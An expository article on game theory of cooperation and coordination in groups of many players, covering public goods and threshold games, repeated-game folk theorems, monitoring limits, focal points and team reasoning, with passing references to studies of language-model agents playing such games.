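# Cooperation and defection among many players: theory, experiments and artificial agents

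## Cooperation problems with more than two players

A group faces a cooperation problem when its members could all gain by acting together but each has some reason to hold back. Fishing fleets that share a stock face this problem, as do states that would all benefit from lower emissions. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They describe a cooperation problem by listing the players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each player gets from each combination of actions. Their best-known model of failed cooperation has only two players, and much of what is true of it changes when there are more.

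### The two-player case

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game now known as the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name. Two people arrested for robbery sit in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual silence to mutual confession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) reduces the game to a ranking of four payoffs, from highest to lowest: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone.

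The same structure appears with money. Suppose two people each have one unit, which they can keep or put into a common fund. Each unit in the fund pays 0.75 to both people. If both contribute, each ends up with 1.5. If neither does, each has 1. If only one contributes, that person ends up with 0.75 and the other with 1.75, the unit they kept plus 0.75 from the fund. Keeping the unit therefore pays 0.25 more than contributing it, whatever the other person does.

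A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and this one leaves both players worse off than they could be.

### The dilemma with N players

In an N-player dilemma, each of N players does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. To defect, or free ride, is to benefit from others' cooperation without contributing one's share. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the two-player definition is not enough for larger groups, because with two players "the other" and "all the others" are the same person. He therefore added that each player must be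 better off the more of the others cooperate, and that once enough players cooperate, the cooperators must be better off than if everyone had defected.

The simplest such dilemma is the linear public goods game, a favourite of experimenters. Each player holds one unit and either keeps it or contributes it, and every contributed unit pays the same amount m, the marginal return, to every player, contributors and free riders alike. A player's payoff is

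(1 if the player keeps the unit, 0 if not) + m × (number of units contributed by the whole group).

This is a dilemma when m is below 1 and m times N is above 1, because for each unit contributed, the contributor gets back less than one unit but the group as a whole gets back more. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) ran experiments with several values of N and m. One of their combinations, N = 10 and m = 0.3, is a convenient example.

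| Other players who contribute | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.3, a net loss of 0.7 whatever the others do, while the other nine players gain 2.7 between them. Each player ends up with 3 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does, but a player who keeps the unit while the other nine contribute ends up with 3.7. Because each player always does better by keeping the unit, universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

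### Schelling's diagram and the smallest profitable coalition

Schelling studied either-or choices, such as wearing a helmet or joining a treaty, where a player's payoff depends only on their own choice and how many others choose each way. He plotted the number of others who cooperate along the horizontal axis and drew one curve for the payoff to cooperating and another for defecting. In the example, both are straight lines that rise by 0.3 with each additional contributor, and the line for defection is 0.7 higher throughout, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. But each player gets 3 if everyone cooperates (the right-hand end of the lower line) and only 1 if everyone defects (the left-hand end of the upper line), so everyone would gain if all switched from defecting to cooperating.

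Schelling used the diagram to find k, the smallest number of cooperators who do better than they would under universal defection, even if everyone else free rides. In the example, three contributors get 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 each, less than the 1 they would have had under universal defection. Four get 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 each, so k is 4. The break-even formula of Isaac and colleagues gives the same answer. For each unit a player contributes, the others must contribute (1 − m)/m units for that player to break even. Here that is 2.33 units, so three other contributors are enough, making four in total.

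A coalition can be profitable without being stable. When four players contribute, each gets 1.2, while each of the six free riders gets 2.2. If one of the four quit and the other three kept contributing, the one who quit would get 1.9. The four therefore need an enforceable agreement or another incentive to keep contributing, such as the prospect of meeting again.

Curves of other shapes describe other situations. If some whalers agree to a quota, more whales are left for those who stay outside it, so the temptation to defect grows with the number who cooperate. When members split the fixed cost of a lighthouse, each new member lowers everyone else's share, so joining becomes cheaper as the group grows. The group's total payoff may also peak before everyone cooperates. Schelling's example is smallpox vaccination, which carries a small risk and adds little protection once most people have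 had it.

By the end of his analysis, Schelling no longer thought the many-player dilemma deserved special status. He saw the general problem as any situation in which people choosing separately reach an outcome they could improve on by choosing together. He divided these situations by the remedy they need. In some, the better outcome sustains itself once players expect it. Others, including the dilemma, require coercion, an enforceable contract, or a way to make each player's choice conditional on everyone else's.

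### Types of group game

Schelling's division helps to sort the games that researchers use to study groups by what prevents a good outcome. In the linear public goods game, the only obstacle is temptation. Assurance does not help, because a player who is certain that the other nine will contribute still gains 0.7 by keeping the unit.

In a threshold game, the group receives a benefit only if enough players contribute. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version in which a player who does not contribute keeps 1 and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. With ten players and exactly five contributors, each contributor has 2 and each free rider has 3. A contributor who quits ends the benefit for everyone and is left with 1, so contributing is the best reply and the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium.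 Universal defection is also an equilibrium, because a lone contribution achieves nothing. The main obstacle is then that players lack assurance that four others will contribute. A second difficulty is that there are 252 possible sets of five contributors, and everyone would rather be in the other half. The temptation to defect also returns when players know little about one another's intentions. A voter may reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, that a vote is futile if few others turn out and superfluous if many do.

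The collective-risk dilemma is a threshold game in which the group risks losing its remaining money unless its contributions reach the threshold. (Willis and colleagues also use the name for their version, which has no element of chance.) Suppose reaching the threshold takes half of everyone's money, so players who each contribute their share keep 50 per cent. If failure brings a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, players in a group that contributes nothing keep 10 per cent on average. Each player then does best by contributing their share, provided the others do the same. If the chance of loss is only 20 per cent, players in a group that contributes nothing keep 80 per cent on average, so the group has no reason to contribute.

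A common-pool resource is a shared stock that regrows, from which each player may take more or less. Players are again tempted to take more, but here their choices also affect how much is left for later rounds. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, the stock for ten players would start at 40. If all ten harvest with restraint, each gets 2, and the remaining half of the stock grows back to 40. A player who harvests intensively gets 4. If only one player does so, that player gains an extra 2 immediately, but the stock starts the next round at 37.8, a loss that all ten share. If everybody harvests intensively, the stock is gone after one round and never regrows.

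In a weakest-link game, the result depends on whoever does least, as when a single polluter can spoil a lake. Nobody gains by defecting if everyone else cooperates, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether the others will. A similar game with two players is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag worth 4 to each if they stay together, or each can hunt a hare worth 3 alone. A hunter who is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag should do the same. If the stag takes ten hunters, each must be about 97 per cent sure of every one of the other nine (assuming they decide independently), because all nine have to turn up. The larger group is therefore far more likely to settle for hares, even though the players' interests are the same in both cases.

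In a pure coordination game, players have no conflict of interest and no inferior option to fall back on. The difficulty is choosing the same one of several equally good outcomes. Drivers, for example, all need to stop at the same colour of light, but it hardly matters whether that colour is red or green. Talking would settle the choice at once, but players who cannot talk may look for a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoffs.

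Real situations often mix these. Schelling took his title from a *Newsweek* report on ice hockey players, one of whom admitted that going without a helmet was foolish but said he did so because the others did. Some players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, which tempted them to go without. Others feared ridicule, which would stop if everybody wore one. The player who admitted it was foolish expected no complaints if the league made helmets compulsory, and such a rule would deal with both obstacles.

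### What changes beyond two players

In a two-player dilemma, a player who stops cooperating hurts only the defector, but in a larger group this also hurts the other cooperators. Suppose one of the ten players in the public goods example defects and gets 3.7 while the other nine get 2.7. If one of the nine responds by keeping the next unit, the defector loses 0.3, but so does each of the other eight cooperators. If all nine stop, everyone falls to 1, and the nine have each given up 1.7 to punish the defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* likewise notes that members of a subgroup that can profit alone cannot refuse to go along without harming themselves. It also quotes David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project ends if he fails to do his part, whereas a thousand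 cannot because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Single actions are also harder to see. A player who receives 2.4 from the fund knows that eight people contributed but cannot tell which two did not. Schelling noted that it usually matters for enforcement whether individual choices or only totals can be monitored, and that people may be unable to reveal some choices, such as whether they fouled a public pond, even when they want to prove their innocence. This makes the first difficulty worse. A player who withholds a contribution as punishment looks like a free rider and gains the same 0.7 in that round.

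Forming subgroups can change the game. If the ten players split into two blocs of five and each bloc decides as a unit, contributing costs each member 1 and returns 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to each member from the bloc's own contributions. Each bloc then does better by contributing whatever the other does, so there is no longer a dilemma. This is one of four possibilities that Schelling found for two equal coalitions. In another, the blocs face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. The result assumes that each bloc can hold its members to its decision, even though each member would still gain by not contributing.

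A coalition can also be so large that the players outside it would lose by joining. If six players are committed to contributing, the other four get 2.8 each and would get 3 if they all joined, so they have a reason to organise. If seven are committed, the other three get 3.1 each and would drop to 3 if they all joined. Universal contribution still gives the largest total, but these three would have to be paid or forced to take part.

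By the same arithmetic, cooperation in a larger group can still benefit contributors when some members defect. In the two-player game, a single defection leaves the cooperator worse off than if both had defected. In the ten-player example, up to six members can free ride without leaving the contributors worse off than under universal defection. The contributors may still not tolerate this, since they may care about fairness as well as their own payoff.

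### Group size

The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known claim about group size in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act to advance their common interest, even when they agree completely about what it is and how to achieve it, unless somebody coerces them or offers a separate incentive to those who help. He exempted small groups, where he expected some voluntary action, though usually less than would be best for the members. Ostrom, a political scientist who studied groups that manage shared resources, records that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

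However, "larger" is ambiguous unless we specify what stays fixed as the group grows. Suppose the group in the example grows from ten players to a hundred. If m stays at 0.3, a contributor still loses 0.7 and four contributors are still enough for a profitable coalition, but each player now receives 30 if everyone contributes. The larger group therefore has much more to gain and needs a far smaller fraction of its members to form a profitable coalition. If m times N stays at 3 instead, m falls to 0.03. Each player still receives 3 if everyone contributes, but a contributor loses 0.97 and the smallest profitable coalition has 34 members.

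Schelling's examples show that whether cooperation is worthwhile can depend on the number of cooperators or on the number of defectors. A lighthouse is worth the same to each ship however many pass, so the number of owners needed to cover its cost does not grow with the fleet. Whaling depends on the number of vessels outside the agreement, because enough unrestrained whalers can make restraint pointless for any number of others.

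Olson's exception for small groups fits the second pattern. With m times N fixed at 3, a group of two has m = 1.5, so each member gains by contributing even alone, and there is no dilemma. With m fixed at 0.3, the exception disappears. Groups of two or three still have no dilemma, but only because full cooperation would return less than the members put in. In any group of four or more, self-interested players are predicted to contribute nothing in a single round.

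Experiments that vary group size must also either hold the marginal return constant or let it fall as groups grow. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. The larger groups did worse when the marginal return fell with size, but group size had no significant effect when the return was held constant. Willis and colleagues study groups of 4 to 256 programs written by language models, and keep the marginal return m times the group size N fixed at 2. The marginal return in their public goods game therefore falls from 0.5 to less than 0.01 as the groups grow, so comparing their groups measures the combined effect of larger size and lower return.

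## Theory: sustaining cooperation by repeated play

When the ten players in the public goods example meet only once, universal defection is the only equilibrium. But most groups meet again, and a player who expects further rounds has something to lose by defecting now. How much the possible loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A δ of 0.9 can represent mild impatience or a 10 per cent chance that the game ends after each round. In the second case, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 10 rounds on average. This number, called the horizon, is a convenient measure of patience.

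### The folk theorem

The central result about repeated games is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) summarises it as the result that rational players can cooperate in a group of any size if they are patient enough and know enough about one another's past behaviour. More exactly, take any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. Under some technical conditions, the repeated game has an equilibrium with roughly those payoffs if δ is close enough to 1. In the public goods example, a player can always secure 1 by keeping the unit, so the theorem covers every combination the game can produce that gives each player more than 1.

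Full contribution is one such outcome, and a trigger strategy can sustain it. Each player contributes until someone defects, then keeps the unit in every later round.

Suppose the other nine players follow this strategy. A player who also follows it gets mN = 3 in every round. A player who defects gets 3.7 once and 1 in every round after that. Defecting therefore gains 1 − m = 0.7 now and costs mN − 1 = 2 in each later round. A loss that recurs in every round from the next one onwards is worth δ/(1 − δ) times its size today, so contributing is the better choice when

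δ/(1 − δ) × (mN − 1) ≥ 1 − m,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(N − 1)).

In the example this is 0.7/2.7, or 0.26, so contributing is worthwhile even if the chance of another round is only about one in four. The threat is credible because once everyone else is keeping their units, no player can do better by contributing.

The effect of group size again depends on what stays fixed as the group grows.

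| Players | Required δ, m fixed at 0.3 | Required δ, m × N fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.33 |

With m fixed, larger groups need less patience to sustain cooperation, because a defector destroys a surplus that grows with the group. With m times N fixed, the patience required rises with group size but never exceeds one third. So if players observe one another perfectly, impatience does not explain why cooperation fails in large groups.

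Players also need little information to sustain cooperation. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives the example of a game in which each player's payoff is the fraction of the group that cooperates, minus a fixed cost for those who do. (The public goods game with m times N fixed at 3 is this game rescaled, with a cost of one third.) After each round, the players learn only whether anyone defected. This yes-or-no signal is enough to support cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection changes it.

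### Mistakes and false alarms

The trigger strategy works in large groups because any one player's defection ends cooperation, but this also makes it fragile. Suppose that in each round each player has a 1 per cent chance of defecting by mistake or of appearing to defect despite contributing. The probability of a round without a false alarm is 0.99 to the power of 10, or 0.90, for ten players, and 0.37 for a hundred. On average, the first false alarm comes after about ten rounds in the smaller group and within two in the larger.

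This changes the patience that the strategy requires. In the simplest case, the only errors are contributions misread as defections, and the required discount factor is the one required without errors divided by the probability of a round without a false alarm. For ten players it rises only from 0.26 to 0.29. For a hundred players, with m times N fixed at 3, it rises from 0.33 to 0.89, and with 112 or more players no discount factor is high enough. In groups that large, contributing lowers a player's payoff by about 0.97 per round, and a false alarm is likely to end cooperation before the player has earned that back.

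Even when the strategy is an equilibrium, it yields much less than full cooperation. With δ at 0.9, the ten players average 2.07 per round, compared with 3 without errors. With δ at 0.99, they average only 1.19, because most of the future they care about comes after the first false alarm.

A group could respond by punishing for a limited time, or by ignoring one or two apparent defections. But ignoring defections gives members a chance to free ride. Finding out whether any strategy avoids the problem requires a result that covers all strategies.

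### Information per player

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove such a result. In their model, each player's action leads to an individual outcome with some randomness, which is independent across players. For example, a worker who makes an effort may still fail at the task. The players then see a public signal that depends on their actions only through the outcomes.

They measure the signal by its channel capacity, C. In information theory, this is the most that seeing the signal could reduce uncertainty about all the individual outcomes. One bit is enough to settle one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The per-capita channel capacity is C divided by the number of players.

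If the ten players in the example see only the total in the fund, the signal has eleven possible values and carries at most 3.5 bits, or 0.35 bits per player. With a hundred players, the total carries at most 6.7 bits, or 0.07 bits per player. A list of who contributed can carry up to one bit per player however large the group is.

The theorem limits how far any Nash equilibrium can depart from short-sighted play. Consider how much a player could gain per round by always doing what pays best immediately. In the public goods example this is 0.7 times the fraction of rounds in which the player contributes. Averaged over the players, the gain can be no larger than

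κ × ū × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ),

where ū is the range of possible payoffs, κ is a number that depends on the amount of noise, and C is in natural units (one bit is 0.69). When C/N is far below the discount rate, 1 − δ, this limit is close to zero and almost nobody contributes.

The proof first shows that if a player's defection noticeably changes the distribution of the signal, the signal must carry information about that player's outcome. Because the outcomes are independent, the amounts of information about each player add up to at most C, an average of at most C/N per player. A player whose action barely affects the signal cannot expect much reward or punishment for it. The limit holds whoever receives the signal, even if only a mediator sees it and advises each player privately.

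Many familiar signals are aggregates, such as a market price or the state of a shared resource. If the number of values such a signal can take remains fixed while the group grows, the horizon has to grow at least in proportion to N. When a platform such as eBay rates every seller separately, total information grows with the group and this requirement no longer applies.

The theorem is better evidence of how the requirements grow than of the size at which a particular group will fail. With m times N fixed at 3, a one-bit signal, a δ of 0.9 and a 1 per cent error rate in both directions, the formula rules nothing out until the group has about two million members. At a 10 per cent error rate, the figure is about 13,000. Smaller groups may well fail too, as the trigger strategy did at 112 players, but the theorem does not prove that they will.

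If the noise can affect all the players together, rather than each independently, the theorem still gives a limit, but that limit doesn't depend on N. The limit applies to the average player. When only one player is tempted to defect, such as a seller facing many buyers, it is enough to watch the seller.

### Punishing one player or everyone

Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that their condition is close to the best possible. Suppose each of N players faces an independent chance p in each round of an audit that shows everyone that player's outcome. The folk theorem then holds if the horizon is long compared with (log N)/p. This is a mild requirement, since log N only triples when a group grows from ten players to a thousand. The construction divides time into long blocks, in which each player builds up rewards that depend only on their own audits. The group delivers these rewards through how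 it plays the next block. The proof requires a separate signal about each player, and Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether the result holds without one.

The paper's appendix shows how to punish a single defector in a public goods game, even though withholding a contribution hurts everyone equally. The method is to vary who has to contribute. Suppose that eight of the ten players contribute in each round and that they take turns at being exempt. Each then averages 2.6 per round. If an audit catches a player defecting, that player loses their turns off and gets 2.4 per round, while the other nine share the extra exemptions and average 2.62, so the punishment doesn't hurt them. Over four rounds the offender loses 0.8, which is more than the 0.7 gained by defecting.

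Collective punishment is far less effective. Sugaya and Wolitzky study what they call co-linear equilibria, in which players' future payoffs always move together in fixed proportions. The standard example is a cartel that responds to any suspected cheating with a price war. They prove that such incentives support cooperation in a large group only if the horizon is exponentially long relative to N.

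In a symmetric game, the best collective scheme punishes everyone when the number of good outcomes falls below some threshold. A player's action matters only if it tips the count across that threshold. In a large group, this is much less likely than the group falling short through bad luck, unless the threshold is so low that the group falls short extremely rarely. But then a single player is also very unlikely to tip the result, so only an enormous punishment could deter anyone. How large the punishment can be depends on the horizon.

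In the approximation used to explain the result, the required horizon grows steeply with the number of players. With m times N fixed at 3 and a 10 per cent error rate, a hundred players need at least about two rounds, a thousand need more than 40, and ten thousand need on the order of ten trillion. Better monitoring does not help, because the scheme uses only a yes-or-no verdict on the whole group.

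The theorem supports Hume's view that a thousand neighbours could not rely on the threat of abandoning the meadow, but not his conclusion that they could never cooperate, since audits and individual penalties might still work. The paper presents the advantage of individual penalties, even when information is scarce, as a new prediction that experimenters should test.

### Players who never cooperate

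These results assume that everyone is rational and that errors are temporary. Sugaya and Wolitzky earlier asked what happens if each player might be a "bad apple" who defects in every round whatever the others do. They considered anonymous games, such as the linear public goods game, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others take each action and not on who they are.

Their argument depends on uncertainty about the number of bad apples. If everyone knew that there were exactly three, a fourth persistent defector would have to be a rational player, and the group could respond. But in a large group where each player has a small independent chance of being a bad apple, having 100 of them is almost as likely as having 101. The group can therefore hardly tell when a rational player copies them, so in equilibrium copying them must not be worthwhile. This means that bad apples cannot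 earn much more than rational players. But a player who keeps the unit always earns 1 more than a contributor in the same round, so their earnings can be nearly equal only if rational players hardly ever contribute.

Neither patience nor perfect monitoring helps here. If m times N is fixed at 3 and each player has a 1 per cent chance of being a bad apple, the paper's formula places no limit on the average payoff in a group of 100, but caps it at about 1.4 in a group of 10,000 and about 1.04 in a group of a million.

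One might hope that rewards for individual contributors would solve the problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, show that voluntary rewards do not. They let players send money to anyone they choose, with a small fee on each transfer. Someone who neither contributes nor pays anybody still does better than the population average, by an amount that grows with the share of players who act otherwise. The authors call such an action population dominant. When one exists and bad apples take it, cooperation in large groups collapses as before. Contributions become possible again if the group can impose fines on those who do not contribute, or if there is a rich sponsor who is certain to pay contributors and nobody else. (Taking away turns off would not work on bad apples, since they never contribute anyway.)

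Cooperation depends on whether the group can push a defector's payoff below the average. In one of their examples, players meet in pairs and know who their partner is. Helping costs the helper C, gives the partner B and gives everyone else X. When X is below (B − C)/2, patient rational players who observe everything can help one another and refuse to help bad apples. When X is higher, bad apples gain so much from help between others that refusing to help them is not enough, and in a large group helping almost disappears. If C is 1 and B is 3, the threshold for X is 1.

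### Strangers matched at random

In theory, players who cannot identify one another can also sustain cooperation. In 1992 Michihiro Kandori analysed a population whose members meet in random, anonymous pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Under a contagious strategy, each player cooperates until they meet a defector, then defects against everyone from then on. A single defection spreads from partner to partner until it comes back to harm the player who started it. *Group size and cooperation among strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) extends this analysis to a population of M players who form new random groups of n in every round.

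Two conditions must hold for players to follow the strategy. Players who have seen only cooperation must not want to defect first, which requires patience. Players who have already met defection must be willing to keep defecting, even though pausing would slow the spread of defection and leave more cooperators to exploit later. They will be willing only if the immediate gain from defecting is large enough. Duffy and Xie prove that both conditions hold in any finite population if δ, the gain from defecting and the advantage of full cooperation over universal defection are all sufficiently large.

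For a population of 12, they calculated which levels of temptation pass both tests. They measure temptation as the gain from defecting divided by what a player receives from the cooperation of everyone else in the group. In the ten-player example, this is 0.7/2.7, or 0.26.

| Group size | Temptations that pass, δ = 0.5 | Temptations that pass, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.29 to 0.70 |
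| 3 | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.003 to 0.36 | 0.005 to 0.85 |
| 12 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.90 |

With a temptation of 0.26, the conditions for sustaining cooperation do not hold in pairs at either level of patience. When δ is 0.5, a player gains by defecting first. When δ is 0.9, no player would defect first, but one who has met a defector might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection, so the threat of punishment may not be credible. With the same temptation in groups of four or more, the conditions hold at both levels.

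Patient players can sustain cooperation more easily in larger groups, because defection spreads faster when each defector meets more people. This holds even though Duffy and Xie keep the payoff from full cooperation constant, so that each cooperator contributes less to each of the others as groups grow. When the group is the whole population, defection spreads at once and the upper limit in the table is δ, which gives the trigger-strategy condition again. These results concern larger groups within a fixed population. Kandori had found that when players meet in pairs, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the population grows, and impossible in the limit.

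Contagion is even more vulnerable to noise than the trigger strategy in a small group is to bad luck, because nobody can trace where a defection began or stop the response. Glenn Ellison, who developed Kandori's analysis, pointed out that one "crazy" player who always defects is enough to undo cooperation. He thought it implausible that everyone in a large population would be rational and know the others' strategies.

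### Many equilibria

These theorems establish what a group could sustain but do not predict what it will do. Universal defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated public goods game at every discount factor, even when players are patient enough to sustain other equilibria.

In the ten-player example, suppose that only some players contribute and that any lapse by one of them leads to universal defection. With c contributors, each is willing to continue if δ is at least (1 − m)/(m(c − 1)). This threshold is 0.29 for nine contributors and 0.78 for four, so the smallest profitable coalition, which could not hold together in a single round, can do so if its members are patient enough. If δ is 0.8, any set of four or more players can contribute in equilibrium while everyone else free rides for ever. There are 848 such sets, and rotas or less severe punishments allow further equilibria. Every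 player prefers each of these 848 outcomes to universal defection, but would rather be among the free riders.

Sugaya and Wolitzky note that standard results of this kind show little about which strategies a large group must use. Their own theorems rule out some, such as collective punishment in very large groups, but many remain. Duffy and Xie also point out that universal defection is an equilibrium in their game, and they used robot players in their experiment partly to remove uncertainty about what others would do. An equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by deviating when all the others follow it. A patient player should contribute if they expect the other nine to use the trigger strategy, and defect if they expect the others to defect. Repetition does not determine which of these the players will expect in the first round.

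## Theory: coordinating without communication

Repeated play gives a group many equilibria, and its members still have to arrive at the same one. The difficulty is clearest when nobody is tempted to defect. Suppose five people sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each has the same ten buttons, and all five win the same prize if they press the same button, whichever one it is. If everyone presses at random, the other four match the first person's choice with probability (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

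Nash equilibrium barely helps these players. Of the 100,000 possible combinations, ten win. In another 450, four players match and the fifth would gain by switching. In the remaining 99,540, no player can produce a match by switching alone, so nobody can gain alone and each combination counts as an equilibrium. A stricter definition, under which every player must lose by switching, leaves only the ten winning combinations. Their payoffs are identical, so the definition gives players no basis for choosing among them.

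### Focal points

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people coordinate without communicating by finding a focal point, using details that a table of payoffs leaves out. Two people who must meet in New York, with no time or place arranged, have thousands of options, but many of those he asked chose Grand Central Station at noon. Each player looks for the option that everyone will expect everyone else to expect, rather than the one they like best or think the others like best.

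An option can stand out because of precedent, symmetry, position or accident, and Schelling thought that finding it took imagination at least as much as logic. Which option stands out also depends on the alternatives. Two lost parachutists trying to meet would head for the crossroads if their map showed one crossroads and many houses, but for the house if it showed one house and many crossroads.

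Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, express the idea as a salience function, which scores each equilibrium by how much it stands out to a player. The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. They note that a group is sure to have a single focal point only under strong assumptions, such as all players scoring the options alike and breaking ties the same way. For example, when two people must name the same number from 1 to 100, 1 and 100 stand out as the extremes and 50 as the middle. Players who recognise both principles can still choose different numbers if they disagree about which principle takes priority.

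### Convention

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how precedent helps a group solve a recurring coordination problem. The group may solve it the first time by agreement, salience or luck. That solution then stands out the next time, and each success strengthens the expectation that others will follow it again.

On Lewis's account, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if nearly everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. A different regularity must have been workable, just as people who drive on the right could all have driven on the left. Nearly everyone must also want the others to conform, which separates conventions from failures of cooperation. Universal defection is an equilibrium in the ten-player public goods example, but it is not a convention, because each player would gain 0.3 if another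 player contributed.

Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge, which game theorists usually describe as an endless series in which everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Common Knowledge and the Theory of Interaction* objects that common knowledge in this sense cannot be "bootstrapped", because players always need some of it to gain more. Lewis's own version starts from a shared basis, such as an event that people can see one another witnessing. With that basis, people don't have to think through the endless series, but they must already interpret the event the same way, so the objection still applies to players with no shared background.

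### What counts as success

Suppose each player independently picks the salient option with probability 0.9. Whether a larger group does worse depends on what it has to achieve.

| Players | All pick the salient option | More than half pick it | Two players drawn at random both pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 59% | 99% | 81% |
| 20 | 12% | over 99.99% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | over 99.99% | 81% |

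If one mismatch ruins the result, larger groups are much less likely to succeed. For twenty players to succeed as often as two do, each would have to pick the salient option about 99 per cent of the time. If people meet in pairs, like drivers on a narrow road, the size of the population makes no difference. If a majority is enough, as when people choose which messaging service to join, a larger group is more likely to succeed.

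The usual measure of coordination corresponds to the last column. Aharon and colleagues use the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group picked the same option. If n people choose and m_j of them pick option j, the index is the sum of m_j(m_j − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). A group in which 18 of 20 people agree and the other two each pick something different scores 0.81, even though it would fail at any task that requires all 20 to pick the same option.

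### Why a salient option is worth choosing

Theorists disagree about why it makes sense to choose what stands out. One family of explanations assumes that players reason only to a limited depth. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses by instinct, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy models are similar, except that each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels.

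In these models, a slight instinctive bias is enough to produce coordination. Suppose level-0 players press one of the ten buttons 19 per cent of the time and each of the others 9 per cent. A level-1 player with a single partner has a 19 per cent chance of matching with the favoured button and a 9 per cent chance with any other, so always presses the favoured one. Players at level 2 and above then do the same. With four partners who must all match, success is unlikely whichever button the player presses, but it is about twenty times as likely with the favoured button as with any other.

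The explanation does not require common knowledge, but it assumes that every player above level 0 wrongly believes everyone else reasons less deeply. It also takes the instinctive bias as given, so the accuracy of its predictions depends on how well the modeller guesses what unreflective people do.

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a rival account called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" before "What should I do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does their own part in it. Bacharach's favourite example has two buttons. If both players press High, each gets 2. If both press Low, each gets 1, and if they press different buttons, both get nothing. Although High seems obviously right, an individual reasoner should press it only if they believe the other player is more than one third likely to do so, and both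 pressing Low is also an equilibrium. A team reasoner presses High because both pressing it is best for the pair. In the ten-button game, a team reasoner looks for a rule that would lead everyone to the same button if everyone followed it, such as "press the one that stands out".

The two accounts sometimes recommend different choices. If the options are three famous cities and one obscure village, few people would pick the village by instinct, so a level-1 player chooses whichever city is most popular. A team reasoner may prefer the village, because "choose the odd one out" identifies a single option, whereas "choose a famous city" leaves three. Bardsley and colleagues used this contrast in experiments that asked some people to pick an option, others to guess a partner's pick, and others to coordinate.

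Team reasoning also reaches well beyond coordination. In the public goods example, a team reasoner would contribute for the sake of the group's total, while a level-1 player would keep the unit. Bacharach and Sugden differ on what happens when some players may not think as a team. Bacharach's team reasoner does what is best for the group given the chance that others fail to do their part, which here still means contributing. Sugden's takes part only with reason to believe that the others are reasoning in the same way. An explanation that makes coordination easy thus risks predicting more cooperation in dilemmas than a group will deliver, unless it also says when people think as a team. (Neither version relies on superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike can expect to make the same choice.)

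### The objection from strict rationality

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in "Rationality and Salience" (1989) that salience by itself gives a perfectly rational player no reason to act. If two players are trying to press the same button, each should press the red one if they expect the other to, but the same is true of any other button. Both players may notice the red button and know that they both notice it, but this does not give either of them the expectation they need.

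David Gauthier's "Coordination" (1975) had offered a way out by redescribing the choice. Each player either seeks the salient option or ignores salience and presses at random. If my partner seeks it, I match for certain by seeking it too and 10 per cent of the time by pressing at random. If my partner presses at random, I match 10 per cent of the time either way. Seeking is therefore never worse and sometimes much better. This also holds for five players who must all match.

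But the redescription works by leaving out options. A player could also decide to press the seventh button from the left, which would succeed equally well if the others did the same. Including all the options restores the symmetry, so Gauthier's argument helps only players who already see the choice in his terms.

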